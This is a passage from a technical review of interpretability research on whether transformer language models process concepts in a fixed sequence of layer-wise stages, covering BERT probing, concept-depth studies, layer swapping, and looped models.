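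This measure can't show a concept fading, because a probe given every layer up to layer 6 can still use the information from layer 2. It also places the tasks earlier than the mixing weights do. In the 24-layer BERT, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The two measures agree much better on the order of the tasks than on their depth.

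### Re-examinations of the BERT result

The order may partly reflect how much text each task requires. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the expected-layer analysis for seven tasks and measured context length, the distance between the first and last tokens involved in a label. For several tasks, including coreference, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

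Differences in context length can reverse the apparent order of two tasks. Suppose a network resolves short dependencies at layer 3 and long ones at layer 7, and short entity names at layer 4 and long ones at layer 8. At either length, it resolves dependencies one layer earlier. But if 90% of the dependencies are long and 90% of the entity names are short, the average layer is 6.6 for dependencies and 4.4 for entity names, so dependencies seem to come later. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the apparent order of these two tasks in BERT can reverse in this way.

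Varying the mix of lengths can produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks, so the original averages don't establish a single order. But seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so the data still exclude 96% of them and support a weak ordering.

The layers where a property is readable can also differ from those where the network depends on it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing part-of-speech information, which early layers supposedly handle, did much more damage in the upper layers, lowering accuracy by 41 points at layer 11. This may be partly because late removal leaves fewer layers to repair the damage. BERT also needs information about a missing word's part of speech when it makes its prediction, so keeping or rebuilding that information would be useful.

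De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found that in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, even the information for a single task, part-of-speech tagging, was spread over different parts of the network. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, went further and concluded that the pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using a probe that also took account of token position, random seed and stage of training, they found stronger regularities than those based on layer depth.

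### Do harder concepts need deeper layers?

In a more recent version of the idea, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Exploring Concept Depth* that models typically acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. They fitted linear probes to every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, using nine datasets. Probes for whether a city is in a given country quickly approached perfect accuracy, while those for questions that require several reasoning steps often stayed below 70%.

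The evidence for this is partly circular, because the study used the probe curves to help decide which datasets were complex. The study also had three language models answer the questions directly, which gives a more independent measure of difficulty, but the two measures disagree in places.

| Dataset | Accuracy when asked directly | Final category |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 59% | complex |
| Common-knowledge claims | 65% | easy |
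| Sarcastic headlines | 66% | easy |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 70% | complex |
| Counterfactual statements | 71% | complex |
| Hate speech | 76% | easy |
| Short movie reviews | 91% | easy |
| Cities and countries | 92% | easy |
| Long movie reviews | 94% | easy |

Two of the three datasets that were hardest under direct questioning ended up in the easy category. The common-knowledge claims were placed there because probe accuracy levelled off early. An early plateau can mean that a concept is easy or that the probe never learned to read it well.

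The two reasoning datasets don't fit a simple progression either. Their accuracy curves tended to be bell-shaped, peaking in the middle layers. The coin-flip test set had only about 100 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. That curve may be mostly noise. StrategyQA's test set was more than four times as large.

Jin and colleagues also summarise each curve by its "jumping point", the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. This measure detects sudden rises but misses gradual ones. If accuracy starts at 50% and each layer multiplies it by 1.025, it reaches 82% after 20 layers without a jumping point. The measure also ignores any later dip or recovery.

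The depth at which a concept appears depends on more than the concept itself. In Gemma-2B, putting a meaningless string such as "aaa" before the text delayed the rise in probe accuracy for sentiment and sarcasm to later layers, and so did storing the model's weights at 8-bit precision. In larger models of the same family, accuracy tended to level off earlier. A chart showing the depth at which each concept appears would therefore need a separate version for each model, and perhaps for each kind of input.

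### Deleting and swapping layers

Researchers can also look for stages by disturbing the layers and measuring the effect. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Except when the change involved the first layer or, in some models, the last, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial.

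Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, including some from Microsoft's Phi models, to propose four stages:

1. Detokenization combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention focuses most on nearby tokens in these early layers.
2. Feature engineering builds up properties of the text. The logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.
3. Prediction ensembling turns those properties into candidate tokens. Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of depth.
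4. Residual sharpening removes features the model no longer needs. Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

The fourth stage would help explain why many concepts fade near the output, though Lad and colleagues didn't track any labelled concept through it. They warn that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that different kinds of token may be processed differently.

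Surviving a swap is strange evidence for fixed stages, since it shows that order often doesn't matter much. If two neighbouring layers add f and g to the stream, the outputs in the normal and swapped orders differ by

$$\big[g(h+f(h))-g(h)\big]-\big[f(h+g(h))-f(h)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much g's output changes when f's output is added to its input, and the second is the same quantity with f and g exchanged. A harmless swap therefore usually means that neither layer depends much on the other. Harmless swaps are compatible with broad stages that each span many layers, because a swap moves a layer by only one place. They count against a finer pipeline in which each layer builds on the output of the layer just before it.

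Average accuracy can also hide the cases where order matters most. If 5% of tokens required a strict sequence of steps and a swap ruined all of them, overall accuracy could still be 95%.

Comparing models of different depths gives better evidence for a shared sequence. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fitted linear maps between the layers of two models and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to spread the same kind of computation over more layers, as the 24-layer BERT did.

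Other proposals divide networks differently. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who explained the compression valley, describe three stages in which the network mixes information between tokens, compresses it, and refines the prediction. Sawmya and colleagues compared the activations of Pythia-12B's layers and also found three blocks, but these were layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 35, and layer 36. The middle block covers 32 of the 36 layers, so this division gives very little information about the order of processing within that block. The first and last blocks aren't entirely distinct, since dictionaries trained on early layers become active again at the output. Because the boundaries depend so much on the measurement, the stages are probably useful descriptions of gradual trends rather than separate parts of the network.

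### Testing the order of seven concepts

Henry predicted that seven concepts, from negation to credibility, would peak in a consistent order across architectures, even if the exact depths varied. To test this, he ranked the concepts in each of 29 base models by the depth of their main region and compared each ranking with the average order over all the models.

The comparison uses a rank correlation, τ. Seven concepts form 21 pairs, and

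$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{21}.$$

The result depends on which region counts as the main one when a concept has several.

| Analysis | Main region | Median τ | Pairs in the consensus order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 concepts, 29 models | highest score | +0.05 | 11 of 21 |
| 7 concepts, 29 models | tallest peak | +0.43 | 15 of 21 |
| 17 concepts, 28 models | tallest peak | +0.404 | about 70% |

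The score combines a peak's prominence with the region's width and other factors. The order it gives is no more consistent across models than chance would produce (p = 0.54). Seventeen models agreed with the consensus more than they disagreed, and 12 did the reverse. Using the tallest peak instead gives a moderate common order. Henry treats the score's result as primary because the score is his settled definition, so he counts the prediction as unsupported for the seven concepts.

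A concept with two peaks can upset such a ranking. In GPT-2 XL, credibility has a small peak at layer 9 and a large one at layer 45, while the main peaks of the other six concepts lie between layers 13 and 25. Credibility therefore ranks last if the deep peak is used and first if the shallow one is. Moving it from one end to the other reverses six of the 21 pairs, which can change τ by up to 0.57, more than the difference between Henry's two results. Both definitions would probably give the deep peak in this model, but the choice may be closer in others.

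Some of the ranking is also unreliable. Five of the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL peak between layers 21 and 25, and the typical shift that Henry found with new texts would be four or five layers in this model, enough to change their order.

The 17-concept analysis is the best evidence for a common order. Of its 28 models, 27 had a positive correlation and none had a negative one. The concepts' average depths ranged from 21% for specificity to 81% for exfiltration (a model copying itself or its data elsewhere). But the analysis used each concept's tallest peak, so it doesn't show which definition is better. Recognising the more abstract concepts might also require more of the text, in which case Slobodkin and colleagues' objection would apply here too. Ranking the concepts once by their first peak and once by their last would avoid choosing a main region, and would test separately whether models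 share an order of appearance and an order of return.

### What a second peak contradicts

Phones are readable at two depths in one version of wav2vec 2.0, so not every concept has a single layer. Models could still share a common order of operations. For example, every model might make concept A readable at 20% of depth, B at 50%, and A again at 80%.

The weak form can even predict that some concepts will return. A language model has to output a token, so token-level information that fades in the middle layers should become easier to read again when the model prepares its output.

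A second peak can be evidence against the strong form, depending on what causes it. If the network analyses a sentence's grammar at layer 5 and does the same kind of analysis again at layer 20, grammar doesn't have its own layers. But grammar might also become easier to read at layer 20 without any new analysis, for example if attention has copied the result from another token. A change in the order of stages from one input to the next would be more direct evidence against the strong form.

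### Does the order change with the input?

Tenney and colleagues saw such changes in individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", an entity probe on BERT first labelled "toronto" as a city. It switched to the correct label, an organisation (the sports team), only after a semantic probe had labelled "toronto" as the thing being beaten. The correct entity label therefore came after the semantic one, even though entity labelling seems to be the earlier stage. They chose ambiguous sentences to illustrate this, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often.

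Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B suggest the same conclusion, since the answer became readable before the first middle entity only for four-step questions.

Studies disagree about whether harder inputs use more layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that the depth of processing didn't change with the complexity of the input, and *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models didn't use significantly more depth for harder problems. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that earlier tests were too loosely controlled. They tested models on short stories about families, where the model has to combine two to ten relationships to work out another, such as "grandson". The answer is always a single token, so the model does all the work before it writes anything.

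In every pretrained model, the logit lens showed family words as highly likely from about two thirds of the way through the layers, which supports the weak form. In some larger models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference, but they were also poor at the task.

Curth and colleagues then changed one relationship in a story and copied activations from the original story into the changed one, one token and layer at a time. This shows at which layer information about that relationship leaves its token and at which layer it reaches the last token. For longer chains, the information generally left its token at an earlier layer. Each setting used at most 30 stories, so the averages are better evidence than the exact layers.

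Further training on the task changed the order in which information about the story's relationships reached the final token. In most of the pretrained models, the last relationship arrived last. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the last relationship tended to arrive first and the first relationship last. The retrained models also began combining relationships in the earliest layers, where the pretrained models were still assembling words.

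They lost their general ability to model language in the process. Models trained more lightly, by adjusting only attention, kept both that ability and the initial stage of assembling words, called detokenization. So the architecture doesn't force a network to begin with detokenization. Networks probably begin this way because a model that handles general text has to assemble words before it can do much else.

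### Models that repeat their layers

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, run the same stack of layers several times before producing a token. They offer a useful test because they apply the same weights at many depths. An eight-loop model might spread one sequence of stages over all eight loops if stages depend on absolute depth, but it should repeat the sequence in each loop if stages belong to the layers themselves.

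In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) followed the stages in four models by measuring how widely each token spreads its attention. A token at position i can attend to i tokens, and its score is the entropy of its attention divided by log i. For example, if the eighth token attends equally to four of the eight available tokens, its score is log 4/log 8, or 0.67. In all four models, the average score formed a pattern across the layers that repeated with every loop.

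In most cases the pattern also resembled that of a comparable model without loops. Ouro, trained with loops from the start, had a profile like the Llama family's. A looped model made from a pretrained Llama kept the original's stages, with separate layers before and after the loop handling the first and last stages. The exception was Huginn, whose profile matched no known model without loops, so a network can work without the usual stages. Blayney and colleagues attribute Huginn's profile to its rescaling of the residual stream at every layer, which prevents massive activations.

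#### Dips that repeat with every loop

In three of the four models, the activations soon settled into a cycle. Once a complete loop F returns its input unchanged, so that F(X) = X, each layer has the same input and output in every loop. A depth curve drawn over all the loops must then repeat exactly. A concept that peaks once within the loop would peak eight times over eight loops, so the number of peaks would depend only on how many times the model had run its layers.

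These three models also feed the original input back in at the start of each loop, so a concept could vanish completely from the looping state and return from the input, much as a colour could return through the shortcuts in an image generator.

Ouro has no such feed, and its dip is different. The logit lens is accurate at the start and end of each later loop but poor in the middle. Each of these loops starts with activations that the previous loop prepared for output, and its early layers convert them back into a form suited to further processing. The information was probably still present in the middle layers, because refitted linear probes for the same multiple-choice questions generally did best there.

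#### When the stages drift

Ouro was also the one model that never settled into a cycle. When Blayney and colleagues ran it for more loops than it had in training, its stages drifted away from their usual pattern. To test whether instability causes this, they trained small models that differed in a number ρ, which sets how much of the old state each loop carries forward. Ignoring the nonlinear parts, a loop computes

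$$x_{t+1}=\rho\,x_t+Be,$$

where e is the input and B is a matrix. If ρ is 0.25, less than 0.1% of a state remains after five loops, and x settles at Be/(1 − 0.25). If ρ is 1, nothing decays, and every loop adds another Be.

The models ran at most 16 loops in training. With ρ = 0.25, the stages stayed almost the same up to 128 loops. With ρ = 1, the stages drifted and the model became worse at predicting text. The weights were the same in every loop, so the change came from the activations the layers received. A layer keeps the same role only while its input stays close to what it received in training.
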